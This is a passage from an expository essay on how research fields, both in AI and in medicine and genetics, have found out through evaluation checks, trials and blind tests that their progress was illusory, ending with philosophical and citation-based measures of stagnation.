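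The subfield did get closer to its goal, but much of that progress came from work done outside it. Other researchers had trained large image models for general use, and these made the old benchmarks much easier. Patel and colleagues started from such models and reached 97.2% on cars and 90.8% on products. Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025), in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, found that on the birds dataset one of these models did about as well with no further training as after metric learning. On their other three datasets, further training was crucial.

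Berton and colleagues also tried 34 losses, and the two classics from 2006, the contrastive and triplet losses, both made the top 12. It is still unclear which of the two is better. Musgrave and colleagues had found the contrastive loss ahead on all three datasets, while *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) found the triplet loss consistently ahead on four, including the birds and cars datasets from the earlier comparison. If the ranking of two old methods depends this much on the set-up, a small lead for a new method is weak evidence that it is better.

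### Defences against adversarial inputs

Someone can make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers have proposed many defences and often tested them by running existing attacks and counting how many images the classifier still gets right. But an attacker who learns how a defence works can design a new attack against it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that anyone proposing a defence must test it with an adaptive attack. The tester designs the attack after the defence is finished, with full knowledge of how it works, and has to respect only the agreed limits, such as how much a picture may change.

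The paper also suggested a stricter count, in which an image is safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first four of ten images and another fools it on the next four. Each attack fails on 60% of the images, but an attacker can try both, so only two of the ten images are safe.

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed attacks on thirteen defences and reported on every defence it had initially selected, so it did not cherry-pick the failures. It concluded that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can rely on it, not that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. By then, *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of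 neural activation sensitivity* (2020) was describing adaptive testing as mandatory before publication.

The new norm has not stopped weak defences from looking strong. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a new defence on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. A widely used package of attacks succeeded at most 52% of the time, but an attack designed for this defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. The designed attack needed no new techniques, so the defence had looked strong because people had not tested it thoroughly enough.

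Critics have also made mistakes. The same 2024 paper warns that adaptive tests can contain bugs, and notes that adversarial training, a successful approach that trains a classifier on altered images, was a return to ideas that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed. A failed test is good evidence against a particular defence but much weaker evidence against the idea behind it.

### Machine translation

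In the 1950s and early 1960s, most researchers in machine translation wanted computers to translate well without human help. American defence, intelligence and science agencies funded them for about a decade. But it was hard to say what counted as good enough. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for instance, defined full quality as what an average human translator produces, mistakes included.

The funders wanted an outside assessment, so in April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), began with the demand for translation. It looked at how many translators the government employed, what it spent on them, whether there was a shortage, and how long a scientist would need to learn Russian.

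ALPAC defined machine translation as turning text into useful text in another language without human translation or editing. According to a summary published by the translation company Pangeanic, the committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text by that definition and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also calculated that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. John Carroll's appendix evaluated translation quality, and Hutchins (1996) counts it among the appendices that had as much impact as the report itself.

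ALPAC admitted that it couldn't assess how difficult or expensive it would be to have people correct a machine's output, which left a gap in its case because this was the obvious alternative to full automation. The panel still supported basic research in linguistics and thought that machines might eventually help human translators, according to a chapter on the National Academies website.

Many machine translation projects ended after the ALPAC report, although some American research continued. Much later, researchers turned to shared tests, in which competing groups translate the same unseen texts and the organisers compare the results. This prevents researchers from comparing their own method with a weak version of a rival's, as happened in recommender systems and metric learning. ALPAC was right about the near future, but its verdict did not prove that the goal was impossible. Free services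 now translate general text automatically.

### Who checked, and did the reforms last?

| Subfield | Who checked | How long the problem had lasted | What became of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Insiders | About 4 years | Method designers have a routine check; many users of the maps don't apply it |
| Recommender systems | Insiders | At least 4 years | More openness, but weak baselines persist |
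| Metric learning | Insiders | About 4 years | Uneven, and better image models have changed the benchmarks |
| Adversarial defences | Specialists in attacks | Briefly for most defences, but new cases appeared until at least 2024 | A strong norm that people don't always apply well |
| Machine translation | A panel set up for the funders | About 10 years | Funding fell; shared tests came much later |

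Some of the critics had contributed to the research they criticised. Been Kim, who helped write the 2018 study of saliency maps, had also helped invent SmoothGrad, one of the methods it tested. Serge Belongie, who worked with Musgrave, had helped create the birds dataset and had co-written a metric learning paper in 2016. Others were newcomers, such as Adebayo, who did the saliency research during a residency programme at Google. Newcomers have less to lose from a bad result, and senior colleagues know where to look for problems and are harder to ignore.

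Insiders mostly asked whether the methods worked as well as people said. ALPAC also asked whether anyone needed them at the price, but the others did not. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for instance, could show that a simple method predicted people's choices as well as a neural network, but they could not show whether people were glad to have the recommendations from either.

The gaps of about four years are less alike than they look. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues chose to study papers from 2015 to 2018, and they say similar problems existed before neural networks became dominant. In the neighbouring field of search research, a 2009 analysis had already concluded that reported improvements "don't add up". For saliency maps, the four years are counted from the invention of Guided Backprop in 2014, but other methods were older or newer.

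None of the four modern checks needed a new theory. The researchers used random weights, a list of popular items, a loss function from 2006, and attacks built mostly from familiar parts. The work took time and care, but somebody could have done much of it years earlier. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest that nobody did because researchers could often publish a new method after showing that it beat a few others on one or two public datasets, so they had little reason to make the old methods perform well.

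Musgrave and colleagues list similar findings in image classification, network pruning and information retrieval, so these cases are not isolated. But they don't show how common the problem is, because a study that found steady, genuine progress would have attracted less attention.

Of the five subfields, adversarial defences has the strongest evaluation norm, probably because some researchers build their reputations by breaking other people's defences. Anyone who publishes a weak defence can expect an expert to attack it. In recommender systems, the people who propose a new method still usually choose and tune the methods it is compared with.

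Interpretability is more like recommender systems than adversarial defences in this respect. The randomisation tests of saliency maps came seven years before the 2025 study that compared sparse autoencoders on trained and random networks of various sizes.

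## How have fields outside AI found out that they were off course?

Most of the checks in those AI subfields needed only a computer and some time. In medicine, a check can take thousands of patients and several years, and some fields have gone without one for decades. Heart specialists, psychiatric geneticists and Alzheimer's researchers each relied for many years on a measure that turned out to be a poor guide or is still disputed. Researchers who predict protein structures, by contrast, could measure every two years how far they were from their goal.

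### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

When hospitals began to monitor heartbeats continuously in the late 1960s, doctors noticed that many patients had premature beats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers. They feared that these beats could set off a fatal rhythm, especially after a heart attack. They wanted to prevent sudden death, but they judged drugs by how well the drugs suppressed premature beats, which a portable recorder can count in a day. A measure like this count, used in place of the outcome patients care about, is called a surrogate endpoint. Doctors treated premature beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

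The American National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982 that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains that the study was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. If each treatment had gone to 100 patients, even a doubling of deaths from 5 to 10 could easily have been due to chance.

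The full trial, CAST, enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's premature beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. This made the trial a favorable test of the surrogate, because the patients who got a drug were all people in whom it had worked as intended.

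In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

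Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own patients. Some people die after a heart attack whatever treatment they get, and the patients' recordings had improved. Warning signs such as fainting were equally common in both groups.

One small trial had already produced a warning. In the trial reported in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, another rhythm drug, to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. By the sixth week, 9 patients on lorcainide and 1 on placebo had died. Among those still available for a recording, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. This comparison made the drug look better than it was, because it left out patients who had died. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. They ran the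 trial in 1980 but published it only in 1993, as an example of publication bias.

CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine. As *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, the researchers now tried to enrol patients who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias and so had more to gain. They stopped this part early too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who did not get it.

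Doctors may since have applied the CAST result too broadly. The trial enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result to other conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence.

### What it takes to validate a surrogate

Heart attack survivors who had many premature heartbeats were more likely to die, and drugs could reliably suppress those beats. These two facts are easy to mistake for evidence that suppressing the beats prevents deaths.

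Suppose 10 in 100 patients with many premature heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5 in 100 patients with few. If the premature beats cause the extra deaths, a drug that removes them should cut the deaths from 10 to 5. If scarred heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, the drug will remove the beats but 10 patients will still die. If the drug also makes some hearts more prone to a fatal rhythm, 15 might die even though it removes the premature beats. Researchers can't tell which of these is true from data on untreated patients and proof that the drug suppresses the beats.

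In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. If S is the surrogate, Z the treatment and T the outcome, then:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient got doesn't help you predict the outcome. Premature beats clearly failed to meet this requirement in CAST, because patients who took the drugs had fewer premature beats but died more often.

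Prentice's condition is hard to confirm, because a trial that finds no leftover effect may have been too small to detect one. A more practical method is to take many randomised trials and plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome. If the points lie close to a straight line through zero, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict the effect on the outcome.

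Researchers can draw this plot only after several trials have measured the outcome itself, so a surrogate can save time only in later trials. The line may also predict the outcome wrongly for a new kind of drug, which could have harmful effects that the earlier drugs didn't.

### Candidate genes for depression

Depression runs partly in families, so researchers looked for the genes responsible. Before they could afford to scan whole genomes, they picked "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant. The most popular was SLC6A4, which helps transport the brain chemical serotonin. Researchers compared people with different versions of a gene and treated a statistically significant difference in depression as a discovery. *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 such studies, covering more than 200 genes, with conflicting results.

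Studies that looked for genes whose effect depended on a person's environment used samples that were far too small. Richard Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 such studies from 2000 to 2009, in which the median study had 345 participants. By 2018, a scan of whole genomes had shown that single variants have only weak effects on depression. The strongest variant it found changed the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

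A study of 345 people has about a 6% chance of detecting that variant. A variant with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, so a significant result is almost no evidence of a real effect. The variant's effect would also have to appear about seven times its true size to reach significance, which helps explain why the published effects were so large.

Border and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2019. They chose the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for links to depression, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tested the most-studied variants in 16 of the genes against up to eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity. They also tested whether the variants mattered more for people who had suffered trauma or poverty.

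This came to more than 600 tests. At the chosen threshold, about two should have succeeded by chance even if none of the variants mattered. Only one test succeeded, and each copy of its variant changed the score for current symptoms by less than 2%. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. One gene, DRD2, showed a link in one data set but not in the other.

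Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues responded with a simulation. They could still detect effects large enough for small studies to find, even if coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Their data also clearly showed the effect of a well-known risk factor, childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by 66%. When they tried to replicate 16 leading variants from the whole-genome scan, 3 passed the same threshold, which was within the range of 2 to 7 they expected for such weak effects.

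The earliest studies Border and colleagues counted date from 1991, and CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) describes 20 years of claims about the serotonin gene. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since the UK Biobank, Border's main source of data, recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. The researchers also accept that these genes were reasonable targets in the 1990s.

But critics had doubted the findings since the early 2000s, and most attempts to replicate them had failed. In the review of studies from 2000 to 2009, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with only 27% of replication attempts. Researchers had explanations for these failures. In 2003, an influential paper proposed that the serotonin gene mattered mainly for people under stress, and by 2018 it had more than 8,000 citations. Others suggested that a different variant in the same gene was responsible.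 Each idea was plausible and deserved a test, but with so many ways to explain a failed replication, no single failure could count decisively against a gene.

An expert panel at the American National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate gene studies in favour of large scans without preselected genes. Some researchers still run small studies of interactions between genes and environments. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment* looked for them in 749 people. The researchers did at least check their findings in an independent sample of 509, where almost no results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

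### Clearing amyloid from the brain

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid-beta in their brains. According to the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, this build-up starts the disease, leading to tangles of another protein, tau, then to brain cell death and dementia. The goal is to slow or prevent dementia, and the surrogate for progress is the amount of amyloid on a brain scan. Researchers measure it in centiloids, where 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 is typical of people with mild Alzheimer's.

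*Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal* (Ackley, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that American regulators gave two antibodies, aducanumab and lecanemab, accelerated approval because the drugs removed amyloid. Methods for testing whether amyloid is a valid surrogate already existed, but researchers could rarely use them because they had little access to data on individual patients.

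For years the trials could not properly test the amyloid hypothesis because the drugs did not work as designed. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) compared seven antibodies, three of which (bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab) did not remove the amyloid deposits. If patients on these drugs did no better than patients on placebo, that might mean amyloid doesn't matter or just that the drugs were too weak.

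Later antibodies removed a lot of amyloid. The table presents their main trials as one would to validate a surrogate. The trials measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which runs from 0 to 18 points.

| Antibody and trial | Amyloid removed (centiloids) | Decline prevented (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 54 | −0.03 |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 56 | 0.19 |
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 59 | 0.45 |
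| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64 | 0.39 |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 66 | 0.31 |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 88 | 0.67 |

The antibody that removed the most amyloid also slowed decline the most, which fits the hypothesis. But the antibodies in the first five trials removed similar amounts of amyloid, and their clinical benefit ranged from none to 0.45 points. The trials also differed in length and in their patients, so six data points can't settle how good a surrogate amyloid removal is.

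Santos and da Silva describe a more formal analysis by Ackley's group, which estimated that removing 10 centiloids prevents about 0.06 points of decline during a trial. At that rate, a drug would have to remove about 170 centiloids to prevent one point of decline, nearly twice what donanemab removed. The estimate assumes that the drugs affect the mind only by removing amyloid. If the estimate is roughly right, amyloid contributes to the disease, but removing it at this stage can't achieve much within 18 months.

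*Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis* reports more favourable evidence. In a trial for people with an inherited form of Alzheimer's, participants whose amyloid fell declined more slowly than those whose amyloid grew. However, the analysis grouped participants by how their amyloid changed, not by random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their decline.

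#### Two readings of the same trials

In April 2026, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous summaries of medical evidence. They combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants, and judged the average effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia after 18 months to be "trivial". They also concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to bring meaningful benefits, and that research on new treatments should focus on other mechanisms.

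Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that the Cochrane review averaged drugs that clear amyloid with drugs that don't. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, compared this to testing a vacuum cleaner, a sponge and a mop on different kinds of dirt and concluding that cleaning doesn't work. They pointed out that, by the review's own statistics, about two thirds of the variation in results on dementia severity came from real differences between trials. Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, urged Cochrane's editors to consider measures such as correcting the press materials. Their group included Hardy, who had helped propose the amyloid hypothesis in 1992.

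In October Cochrane published another critical letter, *Letter to the editor*, in which Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026) argued that 18 months may be too short for the benefits of clearing amyloid to appear. The reviewers replied alongside the letter that gantenerumab and aducanumab had also removed amyloid, and that each antibody's effect was below the threshold for a meaningful difference even when they analysed it separately. Cochrane's Lasserson and Sarkar (2026) stood by the review in *Competing values, conflicting views*.

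The critics are right that the review's analysis doesn't support its claim about removing amyloid, because its average includes drugs that left amyloid in place. But the drugs the critics prefer also fall short of the smallest difference that matters to patients, which researchers have estimated at about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, and 2 points in mild dementia. The difference was 0.45 points for lecanemab and 0.67 for donanemab.

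Santos and da Silva accept these thresholds as the best available but warn that they are based on drugs that treat symptoms. A small difference might matter more if it kept growing. *Beyond the Cochrane review* argues that the effects already matter, because patients stay independent for longer and need less care.

Patients also have to weigh the benefit against side effects. In the trials, scans showed brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on antibodies, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, though most people with swelling had no symptoms. European regulators at first rejected both drugs and later authorised them with restrictions.

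The main open question is whether the benefit grows over time. According to EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026), the makers of lecanemab reported in November 2026 that after five years, patients on the drug were 2.05 points better off than people in an outside study. That would be a large difference, but the randomised comparison ended at 18 months, and people who join a drug trial and stay in it for five years may decline more slowly for reasons other than the drug.

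A better comparison is between the patients randomly assigned to lecanemab from the start and those assigned to placebo, who switched to lecanemab later. At three years, the early starters were less likely to have got worse, and the late starters hadn't caught up. This suggests a lasting benefit from starting early, although many patients had not yet reached three years. Santos and da Silva add that decline among treated patients does not slow further over time. They think the proper test of whether earlier treatment helps more will come from two trials in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. Neither trial had results by September 2026.

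Researchers are also testing other targets. In a mid-stage trial of diranersen, which targets tau, patients on one of the doses tested had declined 1.09 points less than the placebo group after nearly two years, according to Volpe's *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (2026). That would be a larger benefit than either approved antibody achieved in 18 months. But higher doses had worked less well at an earlier check, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026). This is a reason to wait for the larger trial due to start in 2027.

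### A blind test every two years

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For a long time, measuring that shape in a laboratory could take months or years, so researchers wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Their goal was for predictions to be about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

Early claims of success in predicting protein shapes were hard to judge, because researchers tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994 John Moult and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to solve this problem. Every two years, laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just measured but not published, or are about to measure. Research groups submit their predictions before the laboratories release the shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the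 measured shapes, without knowing which group made which prediction.

The main score, GDT, lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible. It then counts how many amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 30% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, the score is 60. Organisers informally treated about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. The score therefore measured something very close to the goal and showed how much progress was still needed.

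For the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any with a known shape, the best groups' typical CASP scores stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. Researchers kept publishing new methods, but anyone who read the results could see that the problem wasn't nearly solved.

The contest also showed the first signs of change. In one part, entrants predicted which amino acids end up next to each other in the folded protein. The best group's share of correct predictions rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, as researchers learned to use patterns in the evolution of related proteins. In 2018 DeepMind entered AlphaFold, which accurately predicted 24 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next best method predicted 14. Two years later, a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest ones.

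Outsiders could believe this result at once because DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, could not have seen the answers and did not score its own predictions. If the company had announced the same accuracy on proteins it had chosen, other researchers might have needed years to check the claim.

CASP could not show why progress had slowed or what would restart it. Its main score also covered only part of what biologists want to know. A correct shape doesn't show how a protein folds, how it moves or which drugs will bind to it. The organisers have since put more weight on harder problems, such as predicting how groups of proteins fit together.

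### Why the delays differed

| Field | What researchers relied on | How the news arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Fewer premature beats | A trial that counted deaths | About 20 years |
| Genetics of depression | Significant results in small samples | The same questions in far larger samples | 20 to 28 years |
| Alzheimer's disease | Less amyloid on scans | Drugs that cleared it, with small and disputed benefits | About 30 years |
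| Protein structure | A score close to the goal itself | A standing blind test | At most 2 years |

The three long delays had different causes. Heart specialists could have run a trial like CAST much earlier, since it needed about 1,500 patients and a placebo but no new technology. Geneticists had to wait for large samples, but they could have seen that their small studies were unreliable by calculating how many people they needed to detect weak effects. Alzheimer's researchers had to wait for drugs that could remove amyloid. They can hardly be blamed for lacking the decisive test, only for any confidence in the surrogate that went beyond the evidence.

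A test also settles more when people have agreed beforehand what would count as success. Everyone agreed that more deaths meant failure, so two of the CAST drugs lost their main justification in a single trial. Alzheimer's researchers had not agreed on how much slower decline would have to be, or after how many months, for a drug to count as a success. They now have results from more than 20,000 people and still disagree about whether the drugs work well enough to matter.

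The larger samples in depression research let Border and colleagues test a whole literature at once, including the ideas researchers had used to defend it after earlier failures. CAST, by contrast, tested only three drugs in one kind of patient, so doctors still argue about how widely its result applies.

CASP worked fastest because its organisers had set it up before anyone knew who would do well. No researcher had to persuade colleagues to question an established practice, and a group that did badly could try again two years later. But CASP depended on a steady supply of correct answers that competitors had not seen. Laboratories provided these because they were measuring protein shapes anyway, whereas doctors learn whether a treatment prevents dementia or death only by following patients for years. In fields without such a supply, researchers look for signs of trouble by statistically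 analysing the whole field's publication record.

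## Can a stalled field be recognised from its record of publications?

Since the 1970s, philosophers of science have proposed ways to judge a field by the predictions and explanations in its papers, while most large quantitative studies look at which papers cite which. Both approaches can give reason to suspect that a field has stalled, but citations mainly show where researchers direct their attention.

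### Explanations that come too late

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members keep, and other hypotheses that they adjust when a result conflicts with a prediction. For example, if a planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts, astronomers can keep the theory and look for another body pulling on the planet. For Lakatos, a programme is progressing as long as its revised versions keep predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members only explain results after the fact, or explain discoveries that a rival programme predicted first.

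The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of Lakatos's examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet, and it came back when and where he had said. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia instead, they found an explanation for that.

To apply this criterion to a field's papers, you need to know whether the prediction or the result came first. Papers are often unreliable about this, because researchers can present an explanation they thought of afterwards as if they had predicted the result. Lakatos later accepted that an old fact can count as new if nobody designed the theory to explain it, as when general relativity accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. This makes the judgement even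 harder, because a reader also needs to know what the researchers were trying to explain.

Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), measured progress by counting solved problems instead of successful predictions. This suits research that aims to build something, but somebody has to decide which problems matter. Researchers who make an antibody bind ten times more tightly have solved a problem, and so have those who halve the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. A field can solve such problems quickly for years without getting closer to its stated goal.

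In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the psychologist Paul Meehl wrote that theories in areas such as social and personality psychology are usually neither confirmed nor refuted. In his account, researchers are enthusiastic about a theory at first and apply it widely. Then negative and inconsistent results come in, and researchers make excuses for them and eventually lose interest.

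One of Meehl's examples was "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. A 1973 review of 196 papers from the previous decade found that together they cast doubt on the idea. Researchers still didn't know how real groups compared with individuals in taking risks, even though the number of papers published in the 1960s would have made the topic look like it was thriving.

Meehl partly blamed the way psychologists tested theories. Almost any two groups of people differ slightly, so with a large enough sample a researcher can nearly always find a statistically significant difference. A worthless theory that predicts only which group will score higher then has about an even chance of being right, and could meet Lakatos's demand for successful predictions. Meehl therefore wanted theories to make riskier predictions, such as an approximate number or the shape of a curve.

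The decline in interest is also ambiguous, because papers on a topic become rarer both when researchers give up on it and when they have answered its main question and moved on. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the papers.

### How long should a failing programme get?

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion gives no point at which researchers should stop. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave), he pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a long advance. The criterion therefore has practical force only with a time limit, but one can ask of any limit, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

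Lakatos replied that judging a programme is different from advising people what to do about it. In his view, it can be rational for researchers to take the risk of staying with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it. They must not deceive themselves about the risk or deny the programme's "poor public record". But he added that journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money.

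The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a dilemma. If funders act on the verdict, they may end programmes that would have recovered. If nobody has to act on it, Lakatos resembles a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. According to the entry, his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no developed answer, and Forrai, in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, suggests that he may not have had the resources for one. His remark about journals and foundations is at least a partial answer, since it lets individuals be stubborn at their own expense, but it doesn't specify when a foundation should stop funding a programme.

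Lakatos's criterion can lead funders to close a programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, applied it to research on why groups differ in average intelligence test scores. Urbach concluded that the programme explaining the differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. A funder who had given the environmental programme ten more years after Urbach's verdict would have closed it before this evidence appeared.

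*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) proposes adding stagnation to Lakatos's scheme and distinguishing it from slow progress. A programme that is slowing down counts as stagnant only if the slowdown lasts so long that the programme has effectively stopped. The distinction is sensible, but it too depends on a choice of timescale.

Philosophy probably can't supply a time limit that suits every field, but a funder and a research team can agree on one for a particular project before it starts. Missing the deadline wouldn't prove that the project was hopeless, though the team would have to argue for more time with the missed deadline on record. That fits Lakatos's demand that rival programmes' scores be public at all times.

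### When the classics stop changing

Citation studies could give a quicker answer, because a computer can apply the same measure to thousands of fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

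Chu and Evans found that as a field grew, its most-cited papers took a larger share of citations and the list of them changed less from year to year. A new paper also had less chance of ever joining the list. If more research brought faster progress, you might instead expect new work to displace the classics sooner in large fields. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with so many papers to read have no time to absorb unfamiliar ideas, so they keep citing work that everyone already knows.

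The data fit this explanation, but a stable list can have more innocent causes. Researchers often cite a paper because they use the tool it describes. A 2014 paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, stayed among the most-cited in AI while the systems trained with it improved greatly. *Below the Surface* (2026), an otherwise gloomy account of science, acknowledges that a field may also be mature, with no revolutionary discoveries left to make and only more precise measurement to do.

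Chu and Evans show that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in large fields. To show that a particular field has stalled, someone would also have to find good ideas that its researchers had overlooked.

### What outsiders do after a leader dies

A field may have overlooked good ideas if outsiders bring them in as soon as they get the chance. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this in the life sciences by comparing subfields where an eminent scientist had died prematurely with similar subfields where the eminent scientist was still alive. An early death has little to do with the state of the research, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

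An earlier version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues covered 452 star scientists who had died. After a death, the star's collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The researchers concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still active, and that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

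An increase of 8.6% means about nine extra articles for every hundred, so these subfields had hardly been closed to outsiders. The figure is also an average over many subfields, so it can't be used to diagnose a single one. A subfield that attracts no newcomers after its leader's death might have been open all along, or its remaining members might still be keeping people out. Azoulay and colleagues found signs that remaining members do keep people out, since outsiders entered only where they met less hostility to outside ideas.

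The study's evidence that the newcomers' work was better also comes from citations, so it doesn't show whether their new directions led to more treatments or just to widely cited articles. But it gives a funder a reason to ask whether people with different ideas can get into a field, and the funder can investigate that without waiting for a researcher to die.

### Has science become less disruptive?

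Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied whether new work replaces earlier work or builds on it, and reached a broader and more alarming conclusion in *Nature* in 2023. Their 2021 preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, used data on 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents from six decades.

Their measure, the CD index, assumes that if a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later researchers will cite the paper without citing the works it was based on. It is calculated like this:

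CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If A is 6, B is 2 and C is 2, the score is 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues mostly counted citations from the first five years after publication.

The average disruption score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell partly because the number of other papers grew. Park and colleagues also found that, in titles and abstracts, words about creating things gave way to words about improving them.

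*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that the decline in the index comes largely from faulty records. Some papers have no references in the database, usually because they weren't recorded. Citations to unrecorded references can't be counted, so B and C are both zero, and any such paper with at least one citation scores a perfect 1. These entries became rarer as records improved. The critics add that a plotting mistake left them out of the published graphs of the scores, although they remained in the analysis.

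Suppose every properly recorded paper scores 0.05, in every decade, and a paper whose references are missing from the database scores 1. If 40% of the early papers lack references, their average score is 0.43. If only 2% of the later papers lack them, the average is about 0.07. The index has fallen by 84% even though the research hasn't changed.

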